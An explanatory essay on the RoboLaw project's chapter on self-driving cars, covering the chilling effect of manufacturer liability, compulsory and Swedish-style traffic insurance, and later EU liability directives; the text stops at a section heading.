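# Erica Palmerini and the RoboLaw case study on self-driving cars

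## The RoboLaw project and the authors of the self-driving chapter

RoboLaw was a European research project on law and robotics that ran from 2012 to 2014. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated it. The project's main product, a set of recommendations to lawmakers called *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (the Guidelines), came out on 22 September 2014 and includes a chapter on self-driving cars. The chapter discusses how a manufacturer that fears lawsuits and bad publicity may hold back a car that would already cause fewer accidents than human drivers do. As a remedy, the project proposed compulsory insurance, similar to what motorists already have to buy, which would compensate accident victims and reduce the pressure on the manufacturer.

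The Guidelines still matter largely because the European Parliament took them up. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who drafted Parliament's report on civil law rules for robotics, heard about RoboLaw at a workshop in autumn 2014. She told the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng in the interview *A European perspective on robot law* (2016) that the project's outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament". That work led to the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. According to SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, a commentary for technology lawyers, Parliament suggested obligatory insurance for robots, modelled on car insurance, with a supplementary fund so that no victim goes without compensation. But Delvaux-Stehres was speaking of RoboLaw as a whole, so her remark does not prove that Parliament took the insurance idea from the chapter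 on cars.

### The project and its method

The European Commission paid for most of RoboLaw. The *Project Description* from the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich (LMU) gives an EU contribution of €1,497,966, a start date of 1 March 2012 and a planned length of 24 months. The total budget was about €1.9 million, according to an Economist article excerpted in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, by Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), describes RoboLaw as the first project devoted entirely to law and robotic technologies to be funded by the EU's research framework programmes. It lists four partner universities: the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the University of Reading and LMU. The Humboldt University in Berlin also took part, and produced a study of human enhancement, according to the project's *Final Report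 Summary* in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research.

The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists Palmerini's fields as law and technology, medical law, tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and bioethics. The Guidelines also focus mainly on health care. Of the four applications that the project studied in depth, three are medical or close to it (surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots), and the fourth is automated cars.

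Andrea Bertolini, a private lawyer at the same school in Pisa, explained the choice and the method in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub. He started from the premise that some law already covers every robot as soon as it appears. For example, if somebody built a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller failed to return, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under existing rules. Lawmakers who do nothing therefore leave existing incentives in place, and these discourage the development of some robots. Bertolini suggested that opponents of robots would often do better to leave the law alone than to press for new rules.

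The researchers also gave up on defining "robot". Bertolini pointed out that the word comes from fiction and covers machines as different as an automated vacuum cleaner and a prosthetic limb. Leenes and colleagues instead describe each machine by its material, autonomy, task, surroundings and interaction with people. On this view, a common code for all robots made little sense, so the team examined one application at a time. It chose applications based on their novelty, their likely effect on society and the expertise of the project's own engineers, and left out drones and military robots. Each chapter of the Guidelines explains how the technology works, then discusses the ethical issues, the legal rules and the incentives those rules create, and ends with recommendations to lawmakers.

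This way of working limits how far the proposal on cars can apply to other robots. Bertolini thought compulsory insurance might suffice for driverless vehicles because they would have many users. He doubted it would work for prostheses, because buyers are few and the damage prostheses might cause is hard to estimate. Private insurers would therefore probably not offer policies for them. Parliament later suggested car-style insurance for autonomous robots in general, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning.

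The team also consulted outsiders. CORDIS records three meetings, in Reading, Munich and Pisa. Insurers and car companies attended the Munich meeting on 29 October 2013, along with trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots and associations of cyborgs (people with technology built into their bodies). On 24 September 2014, two days after the Guidelines came out, the team presented them to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee at a workshop on upcoming issues of EU law.

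### Who wrote what

Palmerini edited the Guidelines, and citations of the volume include her name. The chapter on cars came from Tilburg. According to CORDIS, the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) studied the ethical and legal questions about automated cars.

Maurice Schellekens, a researcher at TILT, wrote the legal part. Bertolini's footnotes in the paper for Parliament cite "Self-Driving Cars" under Schellekens's name, with Palmerini as editor, and give page numbers for the legal argument. Schellekens also published a journal article from the same research, *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015). It covers the same ground in the same order, and one footnote still refers to "the ethical part of this deliverable". A deliverable is a report that an EU project has to submit to the Commission, so the phrase must be a leftover from the Guidelines.

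It is less clear who wrote the ethical part, but TILT is the safer attribution. The final report on CORDIS credits TILT, without naming a person. LMU in Munich might have written it, since it had agreed to supply the ethical background for the Guidelines in general, but the final report is later and deals with the cars specifically.

"Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe", the paper that went to Parliament, appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), a collection of workshop papers by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues. Bertolini and Palmerini both signed it, but its opening footnotes divide the chapters between them. Palmerini wrote about Europe's role in regulation, fundamental rights, health care and human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the chapter on liability, including the pages on driverless vehicles, so quoting those pages as Palmerini's opinion misattributes them. The distinction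 matters somewhat because Bertolini went further than Schellekens. He was willing to exempt manufacturers from liability if their cars met certified technical standards, whereas Schellekens wanted to hold them responsible for unsafe cars even when the cars complied with every formal standard.

The following account of the chapter is based on the project's final report, Schellekens's article and the paper for Parliament, not on the text of the Guidelines.

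### The ethical part

According to CORDIS, the ethical analysis concluded that safety is an important value in automated driving but not the only one, and perhaps not always the most important. Other values include freedom, privacy, equality, comfort and the aesthetic of driving, and societies and individuals may want to put one of these first under certain conditions.

The conclusion leaves the conditions open because of the method RoboLaw chose for its ethical work. The researchers set out to map the public and academic debate about each technology, uncover the values that designers build into a machine, and give citizens and politicians better material for a democratic decision. They chose not to apply a general moral theory. Such an analysis can show that privacy is at stake in a car that records its journeys, but it cannot settle how much safety a society should give up for privacy,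 and the researchers did not intend it to.

The values also favour different policies. Schellekens and Bertolini both expected automated cars to give new mobility to people with disabilities, which makes equality a reason to introduce the cars early. People who enjoy driving and want to continue have a reason to resist automation, at least if it became compulsory.

RoboLaw's final report presents ethics as an integral part of the project's legal proposals. The two are only weakly connected in Schellekens's article. He considers only safety and holds everything else constant, including competition between manufacturers and the unease motorists may feel in a self-driving car. He concedes in a footnote that rationality is not the only perspective and that society needs to discuss when and on what terms to allow automated cars on the road. His argument that these cars should be introduced as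 soon as they are statistically safer than human drivers therefore depends on setting other considerations aside, and readers who accept the ethical part of the report could agree with his reasoning and still want to wait.

### Degrees of automation

"Self-driving" covers several different arrangements between a car and the person inside it, and the legal position changes with each. Schellekens adopted the classification of a project group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Most people now use the scale of SAE International, an engineers' association, which runs from level 0 to level 5. The two scales do not match exactly, but the nearest levels are these:

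| BASt degree | What the system does | What the person must do | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | Controls speed and steering | Stay ready to take over instantly at any moment | 2 |
| High automation | Also knows its limits and detects well in advance that it will reach them | Take over after a warning; until then, may attend to other things | 3 |
| Full automation | Also brings the car to a safe state if the person does not respond | The same, but the car copes if the person fails to take over | 4 |

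Even a fully automated car, in the BASt sense, may meet a situation it cannot handle. It then signals the driver to take over, and if the driver does not, it parks, for example on the hard shoulder. The BASt degrees have no equivalent to SAE's level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions.

Schellekens deals mainly with high and full automation, because there the person may stop watching the road, and he defines an automated car accordingly. He compared the wording of the definitions already in Nevada, California, Michigan and Florida law. Nevada required "artificial intelligence", and Schellekens guessed that this was meant to exclude an ordinary car with a brick on the accelerator. Michigan and Florida used "automated" or "autonomous" to define those same words. Michigan also required that the car operate without any human control or monitoring, which might exclude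 a highly automated car because it sometimes returns control to the person. He settled on a vehicle whose technology can drive it without a natural person's active control or monitoring. The word "active" allows for a person who takes over when the car prompts them.

Nobody could buy such a car when he wrote, and manufacturers offered only very limited self-driving functions. In early 2015 Google was testing a self-driving car without a steering wheel or pedals, and most predictions put the first sales between 2020 and 2025. Demonstrations took place in favourable conditions, such as on motorways. The head of Google's car team admitted that its cars depended heavily on detailed maps and had difficulty with anything the maps did not show.

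### Who may be liable, and what liability is for

After an accident with an automated car, the victim may have a claim against up to three people or companies. The first is the manufacturer. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer pays for damage caused by a defect in its product, and the victim need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

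The holder is the person who keeps the vehicle and in whose name it is registered or insured, often but not always its owner. German law makes the holder liable for death, injury and property damage caused by operating the vehicle, even if somebody else was driving and nobody made a mistake. The justification is that the holder created a danger by putting a car on the road. The driver is liable for the same harm unless he or she proves that it was not his or her fault. In Britain a driver is liable only if at fault, while French law can hold a driver liable without fault.

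Automation changes the balance of liability among the driver, the holder and the manufacturer. A driver who was entitled to read a newspaper has probably done nothing wrong when the car hits a cyclist. The holder's liability hardly changes, because the German rule never depended on who or what was steering. Claims against the manufacturer become more likely.

Liability law determines whether the victim of an accident or somebody else bears its cost. Schellekens gives it two aims, prevention and compensation. The threat of having to pay encourages people to take precautions, and a judgment corrects those who took too few. Compensation matters most when the victim is an injured individual who cannot easily bear the cost.

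How much prevention the law should demand is a question in its own right. Schellekens describes two ways of answering it. A duty-based approach looks to what the person was legally obliged to do. A utilitarian approach compares costs, and its best-known version comes from the American judge Learned Hand. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the size of the loss, the precaution is due when

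*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an extra sensor costs €200 per car and would prevent an accident that has a one in 10,000 chance of happening over the car's life. If the accident would cause €1 million of damage, the expected loss is €100 and the manufacturer may leave the sensor out. If the damage would be €3 million, the expected loss is €300 and the manufacturer should fit it. These figures are invented, and much of the difficulty is that nobody has reliable values for *P* for a new kind of car.

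Schellekens holds that any reform must meet both aims. Shielding manufacturers completely would remove a reason to build safe cars at a time when, in his judgment, the certification authorities were far from able to specify what a roadworthy automated car must do. Neglecting compensation would make manufacturers even more hesitant, because victims who cannot count on being paid have more at stake in court and pursue their claims harder.

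## Manufacturer liability and the delay it may cause

The more of the driving a car does, the more likely an accident victim is to claim against its manufacturer. Schellekens expects the manufacturer's risk to rise even with partial automation, where the driver still has to watch the road. Supervising a machine is largely passive, so drivers are more likely to become distracted than when they operate the controls themselves. A manufacturer may therefore have to design the system to keep drivers attentive, and pay damages if it fails to do so. Such claims were a realistic prospect at the time because engineers were still struggling with slow sensors and poor vision in low light, and software for complex tasks generally had an unimpressive safety record.

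### The test of defect

Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking all the circumstances into account. The directive lists three of these: how the manufacturer presents the product, how it could reasonably expect the product to be used, and when it put the product into circulation. The test is objective, based on the expectations of the public at large rather than those of the particular victim.

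A manufacturer cannot tell from this how safe an automated car must be. Schellekens thinks the first two circumstances tend to work against the manufacturer. Its marketing department will raise expectations by praising the car, and the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1973 that a manufacturer must allow for users who do not take every precaution. But the public is not always entitled to absolute safety. A good luxury car needs about 35 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A shorter braking distance would prevent some accidents, but it would be unreasonable to call the car unsafe because it cannot stop sooner.

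People know what to expect of brakes. They have no such experience with automated cars, so Schellekens looks for a familiar product to compare them with and chooses the human-driven car, which does the same job on the same roads. He assumes that society will not accept a step backwards in safety. But "as safe as a human-driven car" is still vague. An automated car does not get tired or drunk, while its sensors may miss things that a person would see, and some human drivers are much better than others. He therefore offers two more precise standards:

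- The car is statistically safer than human drivers. Automated cars cause fewer and less severe accidents overall, though some of these may be accidents that a good driver would have avoided.
- The car is safer than the best human driver. Accidents still happen, but only ones that even the best driver could not have avoided.

He treats the first standard as a minimum. Once cars meet the second, he thinks, nobody can reasonably object to them on safety grounds.

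### What a delay would cost

An example shows how much the two standards differ. Suppose human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year in a small country, and automated cars would cause 60 if they replaced them all. A good driver would have avoided 20 of those 60.

The automated cars meet the first standard, because 60 is less than 100, but fail the second because of the 20 avoidable deaths. To pass, engineers would have to eliminate those 20, along with any others that only the best driver could have avoided, which would leave at most 40. Each year the country waits for this, 100 people die instead of 60, so a year's delay means 40 more deaths. This is why Schellekens prefers to introduce the cars as soon as they meet the first standard.

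The calculation becomes less clear if cars improve during the delay. Suppose one more year of work would remove the 20 avoidable deaths. The result then depends on whether the improvement also reaches cars that people have already bought:

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then introduce the improved cars | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 220 |
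| Introduce now and update every car after a year | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 180 |
| Introduce now, with no way to improve the cars already sold | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

Early introduction saves 40 lives if the cars are updated. Otherwise, the advantage disappears after three years, and from then on the country would have done better to wait. The example exaggerates the problem because every car in it is replaced at once. Still, the case for early introduction is stronger if manufacturers can update their cars, or if they sell only a few at first.

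### Why manufacturers may wait for the higher standard

The statistical standard is awkward to use in court because courts judge one accident at a time. It is also abstract, and only large-scale use of the cars can produce the figures to prove they meet it. Schellekens fears that judges will prefer to ask the simpler question of whether an average or good human driver would have prevented the accident. Under that test, the manufacturer in the example would lose 20 cases and get no credit for the 40 people who would otherwise have died.

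The question is also a poor fit for automated cars, because they fail in different situations than people do. A car might avoid every accident caused by drink or fatigue and still hit a pedestrian whom any sober driver would have seen. Schellekens writes that defending the car with statistics after such an accident would be "an uphill battle". The press would report the crash widely, and emotion might dominate the debate.

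A manufacturer could try to lower expectations with a disclaimer, such as a warning that the car sometimes overlooks pedestrians at night. Such a disclaimer has little effect under Dutch law. In the *Jetblast* ruling of 28 May 2004, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the adequacy of a warning depends on whether people can be expected to respond to it in a way that avoids the danger. The case concerned an airport manager's liability under general tort law, but legal writers think the rule also applies to products. If a company advertises a car in which people can read and then warns them to keep watching the road, many will read anyway. The safety that other road users may expect also counts, and a pedestrian will never have seen the warning.

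Schellekens concludes that manufacturers will hold back cars that society has good reason to allow, until the cars come close to the second standard. He calls this delay, caused by liability law and fear of bad publicity, the chilling effect of liability law.

### Evidence for the delay

Schellekens did not measure any delay. He relies on legal reasoning and on RoboLaw's 2013 meeting in Munich, for which he cites his own unpublished report. The car companies at that meeting stood to gain from lighter liability. He also points out that manufacturers were selling only very limited self-driving functions despite the advantages of automation, but his own description of the sensors and software suggests a simpler explanation, that the cars were not ready. He gives no example of a manufacturer holding back a car that was already safer than human drivers, which would be stronger evidence.

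At the Munich meeting, however, a representative of a major car manufacturer said that the company would assume complete liability when necessary. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, publicly made a similar promise in October 2015 for any Volvo in autonomous mode, and other manufacturers followed, according to Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues. They find it conceivable that producers will accept liability once the technology is advanced enough, but worry about strict liability before then. The promises carried little immediate risk, though, because nobody could yet buy such a car.

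Manufacturers can also add the cost of predictable liability to the price of their cars. If each of the 20 lost cases in the example cost €1 million and there were a million cars on the road, this would add €20 per car per year, which buyers might recover through lower insurance premiums. The argument for a chilling effect is therefore more convincing when a manufacturer cannot estimate the number of claims. Leenes and colleagues make a similar point when they write of products "of which they cannot calculate the risks".

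Schellekens admits in a footnote that not everybody sees a large risk of a chilling effect in Europe. He cites van der Heijden and Wees (2001) but does not answer them. Leenes and colleagues give the sceptics some support, reporting that product liability litigation has been particularly rare in many EU countries. They also cite a view attributed to the UK Department for Transport that highly automated vehicles raise no significantly different problem from anti-lock brakes or adaptive cruise control, for which manufacturers are already strictly liable. The rarity of past litigation only partly supports the sceptics, though, because victims of car accidents have so far had a driver to sue.

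The best evidence that liability can damage an industry comes from American aviation. Leenes and colleagues recount that litigation had almost destroyed the industry before Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994. Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents then became less frequent, apparently because the aircraft's users invested more in safety. This suggests that lighter liability need not make a product more dangerous. But aircraft were an established product in a litigious country, so we can infer little from this episode about how long a European manufacturer would delay a new kind of car.

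### Market forces and the victim's interest

Some legal economists doubt that society needs product liability. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that concern for its reputation already gives a manufacturer reason to make safe products. If so, lawmakers could reduce liability without losing much safety. Schellekens replies that this works only where safety regulation is strong, and that the authorities who certify cars did not yet know what to require of automated ones.

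Leenes and colleagues are more sympathetic to the objection. They note that researchers had found no effect of product liability on product safety in the United States. In theory, too, strict liability gives a producer no more reason to be careful than negligence law does, and only forces it to insure against accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented.

If reputation matters as much as the objection claims, lighter liability might not bring the cars to market much sooner, because bad publicity alone may keep manufacturers waiting. Schellekens includes both liability and bad publicity in his definition of the chilling effect but does not estimate how much each contributes.

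Lighter liability may also harm victims. *Regulation and the Risk of Inaction*, a chapter in the 2015 collection on automated driving *Autonomes Fahren*, argues that any reasonable proposal to encourage automation by limiting lawsuits must also widen insurance. Without wider insurance, injured people would lose access to compensation. They would also lose a lawful way to act against the manufacturer, and lawful action is better for everyone than sabotage or private revenge.

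In 2017, Palmerini and her co-authors wrote that product liability "may have a chilling effect" on fully autonomous vehicles if it became the main way of dealing with the damage they cause. In their view, a technology's value to society, rather than its autonomy, should decide whether it gets special rules. They thought insurance might make up for the shortcomings of existing law on driverless cars, possibly after further theoretical and empirical study. They also warned against relying on unverified assumptions about how rules affect the market, a warning that also applies to their claim about a chilling effect.

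### Insurance payouts as a measure of safety

The statistical standard is useful only if somebody can measure whether cars meet it. Schellekens proposes using the amount insurers pay out for accidents, in total and per kilometre driven. If automated cars cost insurers less per kilometre than human-driven cars, that is a first sign that they are safer. An advantage of this measure is that it reflects both the number of accidents and their severity.

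Measuring accidents by their total cost can also hide the difference between many minor accidents and a few severe ones. A thousand accidents at €10,000 each cost the same as five at €2 million each, yet many people would find the second record harder to accept. Schellekens suggests a correction, such as requiring fewer accidents that cause permanent disability. He also concedes that compensation may not reflect how badly people were hurt. He considers the measure rough but usable, and thinks society has to decide what kind of damage it will tolerate.

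Any such comparison also needs to set figures from early automated cars, which drove mostly in favourable conditions, against human driving on similar roads. Payouts also depend on the law. Where a driver is liable only if at fault, motor insurers might pay out less for an automated car simply because there is no driver to blame, even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

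The EU has since replaced the 1985 rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive keeps liability without fault and the basic test of defect, but makes several changes that matter for automated cars.

Software now counts as a product under the directive, so a company that supplies defective driving software may be liable alongside the carmaker that installed it. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety required by EU or national law. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, its interaction with other products and its cybersecurity. The directive does not compare automated cars with human drivers, so it does not settle whether an automated car must drive better than the average driver or the best one.

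Victims will find it easier to prove their case. A victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include the data that a car recorded before a crash. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court will presume a defect if

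- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If there is a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut each of these presumptions. It is an open question whether it could do so with statistics about its whole fleet, and the answer is important for Schellekens's argument. A court that sees an obvious malfunction in one crash may give little weight to the accidents that other cars avoided.

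The defences have changed too. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But the relevant period now extends beyond the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example because it can send software updates. The manufacturer also cannot argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update or the lack of one needed to keep the car safe. Complying with legal requirements is a defence only if that compliance caused the defect, so a car that meets every formal rule may still be defective. This matches what Schellekens wanted.

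Some provisions of the directive help manufacturers. A car does not become defective merely because a better one comes onto the market, which partly protects a company that introduces its cars early and improves them later. A court may also reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault. But neither a contract nor national law may limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim under the directive, so a single member state could not adopt the exemption for certified cars that Bertolini was willing to consider.

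On balance the directive increases manufacturers' exposure to liability, because it makes claims easier to win and extends responsibility beyond the day of sale. It removes doubt about the status of software but leaves open how safe an automated car must be. If Schellekens is right about the chilling effect, the new rules should make it somewhat stronger.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small businesses, that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Victims generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, its courts will have to apply the old one and interpret it in line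 with the directive as far as they can.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims for damage caused by AI, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Parliament is divided on the matter. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the dispute had split the centrist groups that support the Commission's president.

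The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had already commissioned a study of the alternatives, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025). It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for each, so that national laws do not diverge. Victims of road accidents need such a reform less than victims of most other harm from AI, because the 2024 directive covers driving software and, in countries such as Germany, they can also claim from the vehicle's holder.

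Palmerini published two pieces on liability in 2023. One is "Responsabilità civile e self-driving cars" ("Civil liability and self-driving cars"), which the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists among her publications. The other, *AI Systems and the Issue of Liability in the European and National Regulatory Strategies*, compares the existing liability regimes with the EU's proposals and draws attention to new types of damage that intelligent systems may cause. For some of these, she suggests using the rules on unlawful processing of personal data, at least until more specific law develops, if it does.

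## Insurance for the victim and claims against the manufacturer

Schellekens proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy for the chilling effect. The insurer pays the victim of an accident first, so the victim has little reason to sue the manufacturer. If a defect caused the accident, the insurer may then try to recover its money from the manufacturer (recourse). The manufacturer still faces claims, but mostly from insurers, which handle accidents routinely, rather than from injured people. Schellekens expects this to limit the chilling effect but not remove it.

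### Assumptions and conditions

The remedy depends on two assumptions. The first is that automated cars will reach the market only when they are statistically safer than human drivers, which gives insurers a reason to cover them. The second is that insurers gain when accidents become rarer and less severe.

The second assumption depends on competition. Suppose an insurer charges €500 a year per car and pays out €400. If competition prevents it from raising its price, it can earn more only by paying out less, so it will welcome safer cars. An insurer without serious competitors might simply charge 25% more than it pays out. If safer cars cut its payouts from €400 to €300, its premium would drop from €500 to €375 and its profit from €100 to €75. Schellekens hopes that a sense of social responsibility and the public scrutiny of finance since 2008 will also push insurers towards safety. He admits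 that only empirical research could show how strong these effects are.

Schellekens also requires that liability law keep both its aims, prevention and compensation, and that the solution apply throughout the EU, so that people can drive their automated cars across borders. The free movement of goods already obliges a member state to admit vehicles that another member state has approved, but Schellekens does not rely on that alone because traffic rules and road layouts differ too much.

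Insurers might still refuse to cover the cars. In Italy they have to accept new customers, but in the Netherlands they may turn them away. Insurers have no accident data until the cars are on the road, but the cars can't go on the road until they are insured. Schellekens thinks this problem is small in practice because manufacturers introduce automation step by step, beginning with features such as lane keeping. That is only partly reassuring, since insurers can learn little from cars with an attentive driver about cars in which nobody is watching the road.

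### Driver, holder or traffic insurance

Liability insurance pays only when an insured person is liable, so its value to victims depends on the liability rules. Schellekens examines three possible bases for liability.

Driver liability is familiar and gives the person at the wheel a reason to take care, but it protects victims less as the driver's role shrinks. A driver who was entitled to look away can usually defeat a claim in Britain, and often in Germany. The French rule protects victims better because it does not require fault, though it is also harder to apply once a car has no driver. Schellekens therefore concentrates on the two alternatives.

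Under holder liability, there is no need to decide whether a person or a machine was driving. In Germany, the holder's compulsory insurance pays the victim. If the holder doesn't have the required insurance, a fund compensates the victim. Many countries already have such a system and could extend it to automated cars without radical change.

The Dutch version gives pedestrians and cyclists strong protection, because the holder escapes liability only in cases of *force majeure*, which is difficult to establish. But it does not cover another motor vehicle or the people in it, so the victims of a collision between two cars have to rely on the driver's fault or a product defect. It also excludes people travelling in the holder's own car. Even the German rule does not help holders injured in their own cars, because nobody can be liable to themselves. Lawmakers could make insurance against this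 risk compulsory or leave it voluntary. Schellekens thinks leaving it voluntary might not discourage manufacturers much.

**Swedish traffic insurance** covers injuries regardless of who is liable. It is compulsory for any vehicle in use, according to Sohjoa Baltic's *Legal Implementation Roadmap for Sweden* (2019), a guide to the rules for driverless vehicles. People inside a vehicle typically claim from its insurer, and people outside claim from the insurer of the vehicle involved in their accident. Victims may still sue whoever was responsible, but they rarely do because claiming on the insurance is much easier. The insurer can try to recover its costs from a responsible motorist's insurer.

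This system compensates more people and spends less on legal disputes. But it removes much of the incentive that liability provides, although higher premiums for accident-prone vehicles restore some of it. It may also cost more, because easier claims attract more claimants. Sweden's social insurance pays many of the costs of accidents and cannot reclaim them from traffic insurers. In a country with less social insurance, premiums would have to cover more.

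Adopting the Swedish system for automated cars alone would create a further problem. If an automated car hit a conventional one and was to blame, its insurer would bear the whole cost. Owners might then pay higher premiums for cars that are supposed to be safer.

Schellekens nevertheless thinks lawmakers should seriously consider the Swedish model. A larger share of the money reaches victims, and people injured in their own automated car do not have to sue the manufacturer. The weaker incentive for drivers also matters less when the car does more of the driving. He returned to the idea in *No-fault compensation schemes for self-driving vehicles* (2018), where he argues that such schemes can take over functions of liability law and might make it unnecessary to decide who is liable.

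Sweden has not fully avoided that question. The Swedish Transport Agency reports that uncertainty about responsibility and use is the main barrier to introducing automated vehicles there, and that unclear responsibility makes pricing and insurance harder. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Sweden*, a guide by the law firm CMS, finds no Swedish legislation that specifically addresses the use of these vehicles. Traffic insurance can guarantee that a victim gets paid, but insurers, operators and manufacturers still need to know who will ultimately bear the cost.

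### One accident under each regime

Suppose a car is driving itself while its holder reads in the driver's seat, as the law allows. A software defect makes the car swerve into a cyclist and then into a wall. The cyclist suffers €200,000 of damage and the holder €50,000. Nobody made a mistake, and the holder has no voluntary accident insurance.

| Basis of compensation | Who pays the cyclist | Who pays the holder | Who can claim from the manufacturer |
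|---|---|---|---|
| Driver liability based on fault (the general British rule) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Both victims |
| Driver liability without fault (France) | The motor insurer | The manufacturer | The insurer for €200,000, the holder for €50,000 |
| Holder liability (Germany, the Netherlands) | The holder's motor insurer | The manufacturer | The insurer for €200,000, the holder for €50,000 |
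| Traffic insurance on the Swedish model, with recourse | The car's insurer | The car's insurer | The insurer for €250,000 |

A victim who seeks compensation directly from the manufacturer must first prove a defect. If the court finds none, the British rule leaves both people without compensation, and holder liability leaves the holder without it. Under the Swedish model, both are still compensated and the insurer bears the loss. This protection for victims is arguably a stronger reason to adopt the model than any effect on manufacturers, who owe the same €250,000 under every regime if they are liable and the insurer pursues the claim.

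### The disagreement over recourse

Schellekens would keep the insurer's right of recourse against the manufacturer, because manufacturers of unsafe cars would otherwise escape the cost of the accidents they cause. He expects insurers to use this right sensibly. They benefit from safer roads, so they have less reason to sue a conscientious but unlucky manufacturer whose cars reduce accidents overall. Lawsuits may also be much less emotional when an insurer sues instead of the victim. He concedes that some insurers may sue anyway if they see a chance of being paid.

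In the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini argued that recourse would do little to reduce the chilling effect, because it only changes who sues the manufacturer. He left open whether an insurer is better able than an individual to judge when a claim is well founded.

Bertolini has the better argument about insurers' restraint. An insurer that spares a good manufacturer loses the whole value of its claim, while its competitors share the benefit of safer cars, so the competition that is supposed to make insurers value safety also gives each of them a reason to recover whatever it can. Insurers have more money and expertise than most victims, so they may even bring claims that a victim would have dropped. But their claims should be easier to predict, and they can settle many at once under a standing agreement with a manufacturer. Recourse could still be an improvement if the delay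 comes more from uncertainty than from the size of the payments.

The exemption that Bertolini proposed for certified cars would depend on an independent supranational body that sets detailed safety standards and keeps them up to date. He offered two ways to compensate victims:

- The owner buys third-party insurance, which covers damage to others.
- The victim claims from his or her own insurer or from a special fund, and has to prove only that a driverless car was involved. Users and producers could share the cost.

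He thought both could work equally well and that the choice might depend on which was easier to introduce. The second would pay victims faster, though he noted that no-fault schemes usually pay less than a court would award. Palmerini supported the general idea. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's September 2014 press release, *Presentate le prime linee guida del "diritto robotico"* ("First guidelines on robot law presented"), quotes her and Bertolini together on exempting producers from liability once technical standards guarantee safety, with compulsory insurance to compensate victims.

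Bertolini's exemption would protect manufacturers far more than recourse does, but it would work poorly when a car has a defect that the standards fail to anticipate. Under Schellekens's plan, the manufacturer would pay for the resulting accidents and so have a reason to look for such defects in advance, whereas Bertolini would have motorists pay through their premiums. Insurers could charge more for a dangerous model, which would hurt its sales, but only after enough accidents had revealed the danger. Schellekens's caution therefore seems right for a new technology whose regulators do not yet know what to require. Bertolini's proposal becomes more attractive as standards improve, but the 2024 directive now rules out his exemption for claims within its scope.

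### The 2017 resolution and EU motor insurance law

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to decide between strict liability, which requires proof of damage and causation but not fault, and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever can best reduce risks and deal with their consequences. Parliament suggested compulsory insurance as one possible solution. It said that car insurance covers human mistakes, whereas insurance for robots should cover everyone who might be responsible, from the producer to the user.

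It also asked the Commission to consider a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured robots. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund could benefit from limited liability. This resembles Bertolini's exemption, but limits liability instead of abolishing it. Parliament left open whether there should be one fund or several, and whether contributors should pay once or regularly. The resolution's provisions on liability do not mention RoboLaw.

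EU motor insurance law has changed less than the resolution might suggest. The Motor Insurance Directive requires cover for liability to others and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. The 2021 revision clarified what counts as using a vehicle, updated the minimum amounts of cover and improved protection against an insurer's insolvency. It did not create special rules for automated cars, but it requires the Commission to report by the end of 2030 on how the directive works for them.

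National law still determines who is liable. The directive therefore helps the cyclist in the example if somebody with insurance is liable, but it does not make anybody liable. The harmonisation that Schellekens wanted has still not happened.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

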